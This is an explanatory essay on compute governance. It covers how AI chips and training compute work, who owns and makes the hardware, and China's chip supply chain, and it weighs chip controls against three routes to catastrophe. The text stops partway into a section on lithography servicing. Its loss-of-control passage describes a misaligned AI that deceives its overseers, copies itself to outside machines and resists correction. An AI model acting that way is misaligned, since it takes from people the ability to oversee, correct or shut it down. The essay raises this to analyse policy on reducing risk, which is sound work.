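# Control of AI chips and data centers as a single check on every route to AI catastrophe

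## AI chips, computing power and three kinds of catastrophe

Hardware control is any rule or device that limits who may make, own or use the specialized chips on which advanced AI runs, or what people may do with them. Much of the literature calls it compute governance, where "compute" means the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Governments already practise some of it. The United States, for example, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has revised the details several times. Some researchers think firm control of the hardware could lower the risk of several quite different AI catastrophes, from systems that escape human control to war between rival states.

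### What an AI chip does

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, with instructions for combining them with an input. To process text, a computer turns it into numbers, multiplies those by the parameters, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer, which repeats much the same process. The arithmetic is simple, but there is an enormous amount of it. Most of the multiplications within a layer don't depend on one another, so a machine can do them all at once.

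AI chips are built to do many simple calculations at once. An ordinary processor has a modest number of powerful cores that work through varied instructions, while an AI chip has thousands of simple arithmetic units side by side, with very fast memory next to them to supply them with numbers. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example, and Google and Amazon design their own. The H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, fabricates nearly all the leading AI chips.

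The unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one multiplication or one addition. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which is a speed. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia rates the H100 at roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second when it works with short, 8-bit numbers.

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. This measure is based on specifications, but real performance also depends on memory and on the links between chips, so H100e is a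 better measure of how much hardware exists than of what it can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that over a recent year the world's compute grew 2.6-fold by the 8-bit measure, while its capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold.

### Training, inference and a rule of thumb

Training sets a language model's parameters, which start out random. The model processes a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The computer then measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. In later stages, developers reward good answers or successful solutions to problems. The result is a file of parameters. Inference is the use of that file to answer a question someone types, with chips computing the answer one token at a time.

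A simple formula gives the compute of the main training stage:

C = 6ND

C is the total FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. Running one token through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP per parameter, which brings the total to the 6 in the formula.

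For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. So C = 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a single H100 could do the job at a third of its peak speed, it would need about 1,800 years. Developers therefore train on thousands of chips at once, joined by very fast connections so that the chips can keep exchanging results.

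Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so N in the formula must count only the parameters used. The formula also leaves out the later stages of training, which have grown.

Inference needs only the forward pass, about 2N FLOP per token. For Llama 3.1 405B, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, less than half a second of one H100's peak output. The training run used as much compute as about 47 billion such answers. A service with a billion users would use that much after fewer than 50 answers each. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, research and training together used about half of all compute in 2025 and inference used the other half, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

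Training and inference also look different from the outside. Inference can run on many small, separate groups of chips because each user's question can be processed independently. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) note in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that clusters serving customers need constant internet traffic, whereas training clusters typically read locally stored data. A data center operator could therefore often tell which of the two a customer was doing without reading the customer's data.

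### The scale of AI hardware in late 2026

According to one of Epoch AI's estimates, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI compute worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million was running. Epoch AI's figures also show that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held through 2026, the total sold by December would be near 50 million H100e, though this extrapolation could easily be off by ten million either way.

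Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, and Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little hardware and rent nearly all of what they use, so the company that trains a model is often not the one that could switch off the machines.

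The biggest single site by compute is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile based on satellite images and company filings, puts it at 1.1 million H100e, with a capital cost of $35.8 billion and 946 megawatts of power for the computers. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. At a third of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could repeat the Llama 3.1 training run in about 14 hours. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, comes next with just over a million H100e, by Epoch AI's count. These are outside estimates, many of them inferred from visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the chance that a power figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth at about 80%. No plausible error would hide the trend, though. The record for one site was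 100,000 H100e in September 2024, and Epoch AI found that it has since doubled about every seven months.

Training runs have grown just as fast. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that some laws now use. The largest run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 13 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the biggest runs of 2026 have probably passed 10²⁷ FLOP, but developers seldom publish the number, so outsiders have to guess from chip counts and trends.

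### Three routes to catastrophe

People worry about different routes to AI catastrophe. Three account for most of the concern, and AI hardware plays a different role in each.

One kind of catastrophe is loss of control. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Training can produce such a system because it rewards outputs. Developers can see whether an answer was good, but they cannot reliably tell from billions of parameters what the system is aiming at, and a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently when the stakes or the opportunities change. The fear is that a sufficiently capable misaligned system would deceive its overseers, copy itself to outside machines, gather money and influence, and resist correction until people could no longer stop it. Training such a system at the frontier takes a very large data center. Running it also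 takes chips, even if it has escaped, and the number of chips determines how many copies can run. At a tenth of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could run about five million copies of a model the size of the 405-billion-parameter Llama, with each copy producing 50 tokens a second. The same model on a handful of stolen servers would be a much smaller problem, at least at first.

Deliberate misuse doesn't require misalignment. The system does what its user asks, and the user wants mass harm, such as a more contagious pathogen or an attack on the computers that run power grids and hospitals. AI might increase the number of people able to do such things, since a model can supply skill that used to take years of study. Chips matter here mostly at the training stage, because training a leading model takes a lot of very expensive hardware, while using one takes little. Stored at one byte per parameter,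 Llama 3.1 405B occupies about 405 gigabytes, and a single server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. Meta published the model's weights, so anyone who can rent that server can run it. Open-weight models like this one trail the best closed models by only six to seven months in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI. Some risky tools may never need much compute even to train. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which outdid people at predicting the shapes of proteins after training on fewer than 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of what the leading language models of the 2020s have used.

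The last path to catastrophe is rivalry between states. A government that expects AI to decide future wars, or to settle who dominates the world economy, has reason to fear coming second. It may cut short the testing of a new system, hand military decisions to software that nobody has properly checked, or even attack a rival before the rival's lead becomes permanent. This could end in catastrophe even if nobody wants one and the AI works exactly as designed. The race depends on chips, which are unevenly spread. By the estimate in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e, which is around a fourteenth of Colossus 2. A state that controls chips can withhold them from a rival to hold it back. Two states could also, in principle, agree on a limit and count each other's chips to check that both were keeping to it. These are very different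 policies, and denying chips to a rival may well increase the hostility that makes the race dangerous.

The three paths to catastrophe also reinforce one another. A state in a hurry is more likely to deploy a misaligned system and to guard its models so poorly that criminals can steal them.

### Where the idea came from

In 2018, Tim Hwang, a writer on technology policy, was among the first to draw attention to what computing power meant for AI governance. The fullest early statement was *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), whose nineteen authors came from OpenAI, several universities and a number of research institutes. The paper observes that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects that only a few firms can make. It also argues that hardware is one policy tool among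 several, and that small-scale uses of compute that carry large risks would need other remedies.

A misaligned AI system, a terrorist and a rival government all depend on AI chips, but in different amounts and at different times, so it is unclear whether a single control on hardware could work against all three routes to catastrophe.

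## Why one control might act on several dangers at once

The case for a single control starts from something the three routes have in common: each becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Every route to catastrophe needs advanced AI.
2. Advanced AI needs a great many specialized chips.
3. Governments can control who has those chips, or what the chips do.
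4. So governments can limit every route by controlling chips.

The control would not necessarily limit every route by the same amount. It would also be easier to enforce before a dangerous model exists, as Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*. After that, a government that wants to contain the model has to watch every small cluster that could run it, which is much harder than watching the few sites that could train it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development.

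### Where the argument could fail

Every route probably needs advanced AI, but biology may be an exception. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. For models trained on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Sastry and colleagues explain that it was lower because such models might help someone design a weapon.

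Better algorithms weaken the claim that advanced AI needs many chips, since they let a developer reach the same ability with less computing. Open-weight and stolen models weaken it too, because anyone with the file can skip the training. The effect of the shift towards inference is less clear, because a model that reasons for longer to get better answers still needs chips, sometimes a lot of them. But that use looks like ordinary commercial work, and a rule written for training runs doesn't cover it.

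Most of the other difficulties concern whether governments can control the chips. Smugglers move them across borders without records, cloud companies rent them to customers abroad, and decentralized training might let a developer combine many clusters that are each too small to draw an inspection. A country that learns to make its own advanced chips escapes other countries' controls.

These failures also make one another worse. Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and marks which ones would cause or worsen others. For example, if governments lose track of existing chips, better algorithms and decentralized training do more damage because people can use them on more unmonitored hardware. Several of the failures lead to the training of a dangerous model, after which governments have to control inference as well. Barnett thinks governments could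 recover from some failures, such as a successful attack on monitoring equipment. Better algorithms are almost impossible to reverse, because people can't unlearn a method.

### Why chips and not data, algorithms or people

Chips are one of several inputs to AI, so the third premise depends on a reason to single them out. Sastry and colleagues single them out because they are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because their supply chain is concentrated. They also rate the other inputs and the finished model on these four properties.

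| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but the reasons behind them are mostly solid.

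Large AI clusters are detectable because they fill buildings the size of several football fields, need heavy cooling equipment and draw as much power as a town. But satellite images can't show what the chips are computing, and a determined government could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site.

Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. A chip running one person's job also can't run another's at the same time. Data and algorithms have neither property. Once someone has published a method, anyone can easily copy it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A trained model is just as easy to copy. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte, which fits on a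 portable drive, and adds that a state that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might have no way to prove it to its rivals.

Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Ten thousand H100s running at a third of their peak speed for 90 days perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a cluster of that size is very unlikely to have trained a 10²⁶ FLOP model in that time. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a team of researchers. Governments have hardly used this advantage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own figures, and that none of them has an independent technical means of checking.

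The concentration of supply supports the other three properties. If hundreds of firms could make advanced chips, nobody could reliably count the chips or keep them from a particular buyer. Supply is concentrated today, but that could change.

Governments regulate most products by restricting harmful uses. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules to be necessary for AI but not enough, which is a reason to control its inputs too. Copies of a model can run on so little hardware that regulators will never find them all. A single use can also do great harm, since one person with one copy could design a pathogen and send the design to anybody. Some dangers could arise inside the company that built the model, before it has released anything.

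### Denying, seeing and stopping

A government might control chips by denying them to someone, seeing what they are used for, or stopping their use. Sastry and colleagues draw a similar distinction between allocation, visibility and enforcement, though their "allocation" also includes giving chips to projects that a government wants to encourage.

Denying access to chips does almost nothing about loss of control at a leading American company, which has already obtained its chips legally. Export controls keep hardware away from outsiders, while the danger here comes from the model itself. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) similarly argues that most proposed safeguards in chips are designed against people who shouldn't have the hardware, not against a frontier model already running on it. Monitoring chip use helps more, because a regulator who knows a very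 large training run is under way can insist on tests, but monitoring won't reveal whether the model is misaligned. If the tests go badly, or the system starts to act against its operators, someone has to be able to stop the chips.

Hardware control helps against misuse mainly if governments use it to prevent the training of a model that they expect someone to release or steal. Denying chips to a terrorist group can keep it from training a frontier model, but such a group is unlikely to try when it can download an open-weight model or open an account with a chatbot. Monitoring and stopping computing jobs doesn't help much either, because one malicious job is hard to find among millions of innocent ones.

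Being able to see what others are doing matters most in rivalries between states. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles. If two governments could check each other's data centers, they would have less reason to assume the worst. They acknowledge that openness can also speed up a race in some cases. This could happen if a government learned that it was further behind than it thought. Denying chips to a rival slows the rival without slowing the government that withholds them.

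Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate four possible futures for their risk of loss of control, misuse and war, and the ratings depend heavily on which of these uses governments choose. In one future, the United States denies its rivals advanced AI, partly through export controls, while it races to build superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task). They rate the risk of misuse there as low but the risks of loss of control and war as high. In another, states agree to monitor chips and halt dangerous development together, and all three risks are rated low. If governments carry on much as they do today, the risks of loss of control and misuse are rated high and the risk of war medium, which is lower than when the United States combines denial with a race.

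Barnett and Scher also work at MIRI and want the halt, so it is unsurprising that they rate it best. The ratings are their own judgments and assume that each plan works roughly as described. They concede that an internationally enforced halt carries a medium risk of locking in something harmful, such as a lasting authoritarian regime. An institution powerful enough to stop any data center in the world would itself be dangerous.

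### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows what a shared control can and can't do. Suppose that over some period loss of control has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, misuse a 3% chance and rivalry between states a 4% chance. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is one minus the chance of avoiding them all:

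1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.96) = 11.5%

Now suppose that hardware control cuts the risk from loss of control by 60%, from misuse by 20% and from rivalry by 50%. That leaves 2%, 2.4% and 2%:

1 − (0.98 × 0.976 × 0.98) = 6.3%

If there is a 50% chance that the control is in force when it matters, the overall risk is the average of the two results, or 8.9%. The control then removes less than a quarter of the danger, compared with nearly half if it were certain to be in force.

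The 11.5% figure assumes that the dangers are independent, which is probably false because a race between states makes accidents more likely. If the dangers tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower, though still at least the 5% chance of loss of control.

Misuse is the smallest of the three risks before the control is applied and the largest afterwards, because the control barely reduces it. Even a control that eliminated the other two risks would leave the 2.4% risk from misuse. The route that a shared control covers worst therefore limits its benefit, and beyond some point governments would gain more from other defences on that route than from stricter control of chips.

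Relying on a single control also makes it more likely that all protection fails at once. If three separate safeguards replaced it, each covering one route with the same effect as before and each with an independent even chance of working, the average risk would still be about 8.9%, but the chance of having no protection at all would fall from one in two to one in eight. The single control could also well fail just when the danger increases. A discovery that let people train powerful models on a few ordinary computers would both defeat the control and put those models within everyone's reach.

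### Restriction or resilience

That kind of sudden failure is the main worry of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) rejects nonproliferation, which they define as any policy that tries to limit how many people or states can obtain powerful AI, including export controls on chips, licenses to build models and bans on open weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to build good models is already widespread, and that governments and rich organizations can easily afford the training. As training gets cheaper, monitoring data centers becomes less practical and enforcement has to become more draconian. They also argue that restriction leaves the world dependent on a few models, so one flaw can affect everybody, much as computer worms once spread through the many machines that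 ran Microsoft Windows.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust calculations of catastrophic risk. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but AI catastrophe has no such record and no precise model, so the probabilities people offer are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a fair objection to treating figures like 5% or 3% as forecasts, but the two lessons hold for a wide range of numbers.

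*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is abnormal enough to justify exceptional measures. It argues that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Sastry and colleagues, by contrast, devote an appendix to the analogy between compute and uranium.

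Narayanan and Kapoor go too far here, because chips are a physical bottleneck for anyone who wants to train frontier models. Their stronger point is that the bottleneck doesn't keep a given ability scarce for long, since open-weight models match the best closed ones within months. Export controls can keep a country behind the leaders and still not stop anyone from getting last year's leading abilities.

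Kapoor and Narayanan want resilience, the capacity of a society to take a shock and keep working. Resilience against fraudulent emails means better spam filters and safer browsers, not limits on software that can write an email. Against biological attack, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI, and they don't depend on where the chips are. Kapoor and Narayanan also observe that automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years, and that these became mainly a tool for defenders even though anyone could download them. They acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the American government has been bad at the patient work across many agencies that resilience requires.

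Their critics reply that some harms are too large or too fast to absorb. Barnett and Scher think that certain technologies, such as biological weapons, are much easier to use than to defend against. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start improving itself within about a decade, raises the separate problem of loss of control in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group argues that ordinary security works because most attackers have limited resources and can't overturn the legal order that protects their victims, and that a hostile superintelligence would have neither limit. It compares relying on such defences to using a secure web connection as protection against a national intelligence agency.

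Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero. The AI Futures Project answers that people said much the same about the new coronavirus in early 2020, and that deep uncertainty is no reason to act as if we were safe. That seems right, but it supports taking precautions in general and doesn't show that controlling chips is the right one.

The disagreement depends largely on whether AI will make possible an attack or an escape that no realistic defence could survive, and on how much time restrictions would gain. Nobody knows either. Kapoor and Narayanan say resilience should come first if restrictions would gain only a few months. Yet a few months are worth having if defenders use them, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the large,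 governable data centers to develop defences against what people will later be able to do with cheaper hardware.

A government can screen DNA orders and monitor data centers at the same time. The conflict is over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously promote them so that defenders everywhere have good tools, though they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Barnett regards the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to undo. Governments would have to decide whether to promote open-weight models before anyone could be sure which ones are dangerous.

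## Where the making of AI chips is concentrated

An AI chip passes through seven steps between the first design and a working data center. One to three companies do nearly all the work at most of these steps. Steps dominated by so few companies are chokepoints, because a government with power over those companies has power over the product.

### From design to data center

| Step | Main firms | Time a rival would need | Governments with authority |
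|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, then Google | Google competes already; Huawei is three to four years behind | United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | China: after 2030 | Netherlands, United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Samsung or Intel: a few years; China: after 2030 | Taiwan, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | China: 2028 at the earliest | South Korea, United States |
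| Packaging | TSMC | One to three years | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Months | Taiwan and wherever the factories are |
| Data center | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Two or three years | United States and the host country |

The times are rough estimates. Those for China rely on forecasts discussed below, and the others assume that a new chip plant takes two to four years to build and bring to full production.

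Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to ship about 5.9 million of them in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 23 million H100s, which is probably around three-quarters of the world's new AI compute. Google is its strongest competitor. Google's partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the second-quarter figure, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

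Design is a fairly weak chokepoint, as Huawei's history illustrates. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former technology official at the US National Security Council, says that in 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC manufactured it. The US government then cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei still had its designers, but by McGuire's account it made no AI chips until 2024, when it produced a much worse one.

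The factory has extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which Huawei's Chinese suppliers lack. A lithography machine uses light to project the pattern of a chip's circuits onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, while the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nanometers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. To produce the light, a laser strikes tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, and extremely smooth mirrors direct the light onto the wafer. McGuire thinks no other industry would be as hard for China to reproduce at home. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and the United States also has leverage because the light source comes from California.

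TSMC earns about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue and has an even larger share of leading AI chips. Samsung and Intel also own EUV machines and could take over some of the work, but engineers would have to redo much of each chip's design for the new plant's process. TSMC is subject to Taiwan's government, but the United States also claims authority over foreign chips made with American tools or software, which includes all advanced chips. The United States could use that authority to stop a Taiwanese company from supplying a Chinese one.

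High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory next to the processor, is a stack of memory chips connected by thousands of tiny wires. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it, and SK Hynix sold more than half in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone takes about 52% of the world's supply in 2026, so other chip designers, including American ones, have to compete for the rest.

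Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a small slab of dense wiring. TSMC does most of this for AI chips too, though several other firms could expand. Server assembly offers the least control because many electronics companies can do it, although Foxconn puts its own share of AI servers at around 40%.

Ownership becomes concentrated again at the data center. The five American giants' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Location also matters, because a host government can inspect or seize machines that a foreign company owns. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. That is about twice the 5% Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners, probably in part because the ownership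 figure leaves out smuggled chips.

No government has authority over every step of chipmaking. The United States comes closest, but it depends on the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Because production is so concentrated, a war over Taiwan would cut off new chips for nearly everyone. But Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in the chip supply as America's.

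### China's own supply chain

China is trying to do every step at home. Huawei designs the chips, SMIC fabricates them, and CXMT and the smaller XMC make memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's chips average about 0.59 H100e each, compared with 3.9 for Nvidia's, so its total would be about 880,000 H100e. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

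Much of China's AI chip output relies on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found a TSMC processor and South Korean memory. Huawei had bought TSMC wafers through an intermediary. Chinese firms had also stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American export controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

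Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Half of all the chips use slower, ordinary memory instead. These chips process a user's prompt reasonably well but are worse at generating the answer, which requires repeatedly fetching the model's parameters from memory.

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would make around a million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Epoch AI splits the gap into memory supply and computing power per gigabyte of memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as China can supply to Huawei and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a combined gap of about 200-fold. By 2028 the memory factor falls to 11 as CXMT expands, but the computing power factor rises to 9, so the gap is still about 100-fold and more of it comes from the quality of Huawei's processors.

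Smuggled memory would make little difference. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei does somewhat better when measured by memory bandwidth (how fast the chips can fetch data), reaching about 3% of Nvidia's total in 2028. Bandwidth often limits inference more than arithmetic does.

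The processors are weak mainly because SMIC has no EUV machines. It prints fine lines with DUV light by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips work, compared with 90% of TSMC's. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only about 20% more and doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

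Huawei's answer is to stack one layer of circuits on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is trying this on phone chips first and plans to use it in an AI chip in 2030. Stacking is much harder with larger chips. If 70% of phone chips come out without a defect, only about 12% of chips six times as large will, because each has six times the area where a defect can occur. Both layers of a stack have to work, which leaves between 1% and 2%. But China has strong packaging firms, and export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. At Besi, a leading maker of these machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

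Huawei's Horinger data center illustrates the practical result. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025. Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100e there by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. Horinger also uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with less than 0.9 at Colossus 2. It runs on Ascend 910B and 910C chips, so much of its silicon probably came from TSMC.

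But even today's Horinger, with 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, could repeat Grok 4's training run in about three and a half months at a third of its rated speed. It is less certain that Huawei's software could handle the run. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia. If Huawei solves that problem, China could train very capable models while remaining far behind in total compute.

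### Forecasts that disagree

Some observers think China is much closer. In 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said China was "nanoseconds behind". Huang wanted permission to sell to China, which was easier to justify if China already had good chips of its own. McGuire helped make American technology policy, so he has a reason to think it is working.

Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* makes a better argument for the optimistic view. It holds that Huawei needn't match Nvidia chip for chip if it can join enough weaker chips into one system. Huawei is good at this, and plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. McGuire replies that even if nothing is lost by joining chips together, Huawei still has to make them. By the calculation in ChinaTalk, Huawei would need about 200 million chips to equal Nvidia in 2027.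 With fairly generous assumptions about defects, that would take 11 million wafers, and TSMC makes 17 million a year for all its customers. Large systems could therefore let China train a few frontier models, but they don't give it the capacity to serve as many users as its American competitors.

*Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, forecasts a quicker end to China's dependence on foreign suppliers, by 2028 for the newest class of HBM and in 2027 or 2028 for AI processors, though it too treats the lack of EUV as the main constraint. It cites Huawei's AI chip revenue, which it says rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the *Financial Times* figures in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), which show Huawei expecting $12 billion for all of 2026, up from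 $7.5 billion in 2025. Whichever figures are right, revenue can grow fast in a protected market without narrowing the gap in compute.

The sceptics have much less evidence about the years after 2030. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that China will be well behind in 2027 but gives it a serious chance of overtaking the United States in the following decade. By then China may have mastered EUV lithography, and American data centers may be short of electricity. Epoch AI's forecast ends in 2030 and doesn't rule this out.

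Trends in this field can also reverse quickly. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman found that the best Chinese chip had risen from about a tenth of its Western rival's speed in 2018 to a third. A year later, Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's by 2027. Part of the change arises because the earlier comparison measured speed with 16-bit numbers and the later one with 4-bit numbers, on which Nvidia has concentrated. The chokepoints will probably hold China to a small fraction of American compute until about 2030, and a policy that depends on them for longer is risky.

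### New chips and old ones

Whoever controls the factories controls the supply of new chips, but not the chips already in data centers, which keep working for years without further involvement from ASML or TSMC. How much this matters depends on how quickly the total compute of new chips overtakes that of old ones.

When sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total ever sold grows at the same rate, which for AI chips is now about 2.5-fold a year. So if today's stock is 1, the total after *t* years is 2.5 to the power *t*, and everything above 1 is new:

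new ÷ old = 2.5ᵗ − 1

| Time from now | New chips for each unit of old | New chips as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 years | 5.3 | 84% |
| 3 years | 14.6 | 94% |

New chips would match the existing stock in about nine months, or about 13 if sales stayed at their present level. The formula simplifies an uneven history, but Epoch AI's figures support the general picture. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the roughly 20 million that all designers had sold by the end of 2025. Retirements and breakdowns among older chips would let new chips catch up slightly sooner.

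A government that controls the flow of new chips can therefore change the balance of compute between states within a year or two. If a country received no new chips, its share of world compute would fall by 60% in the first year, even if it kept all its existing machines. For the same reason, a safeguard that designers built into every new chip would soon cover most of the world's compute.

The old chips become a small share of the total but remain just as powerful. Even if every factory stopped tomorrow, someone who could link a tenth of the world's roughly 50 million H100e and run them at a third of their peak speed would get about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days, some 50 times as much as Grok 4's training run took. In a race, compute matters mostly relative to what the other side has, but a misaligned system or a terrorist needs only a certain amount, and existing chips can already supply it.

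### The MATCH Act

Lithography machines accumulate as chips do. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and the Netherlands restricted some DUV exports in 2023, but Chinese factories already own many DUV machines. Unlike a chip, a lithography machine needs regular maintenance and spare parts from its maker, so a government that can stop the servicing has some power over machines it allowed to be exported years ago.

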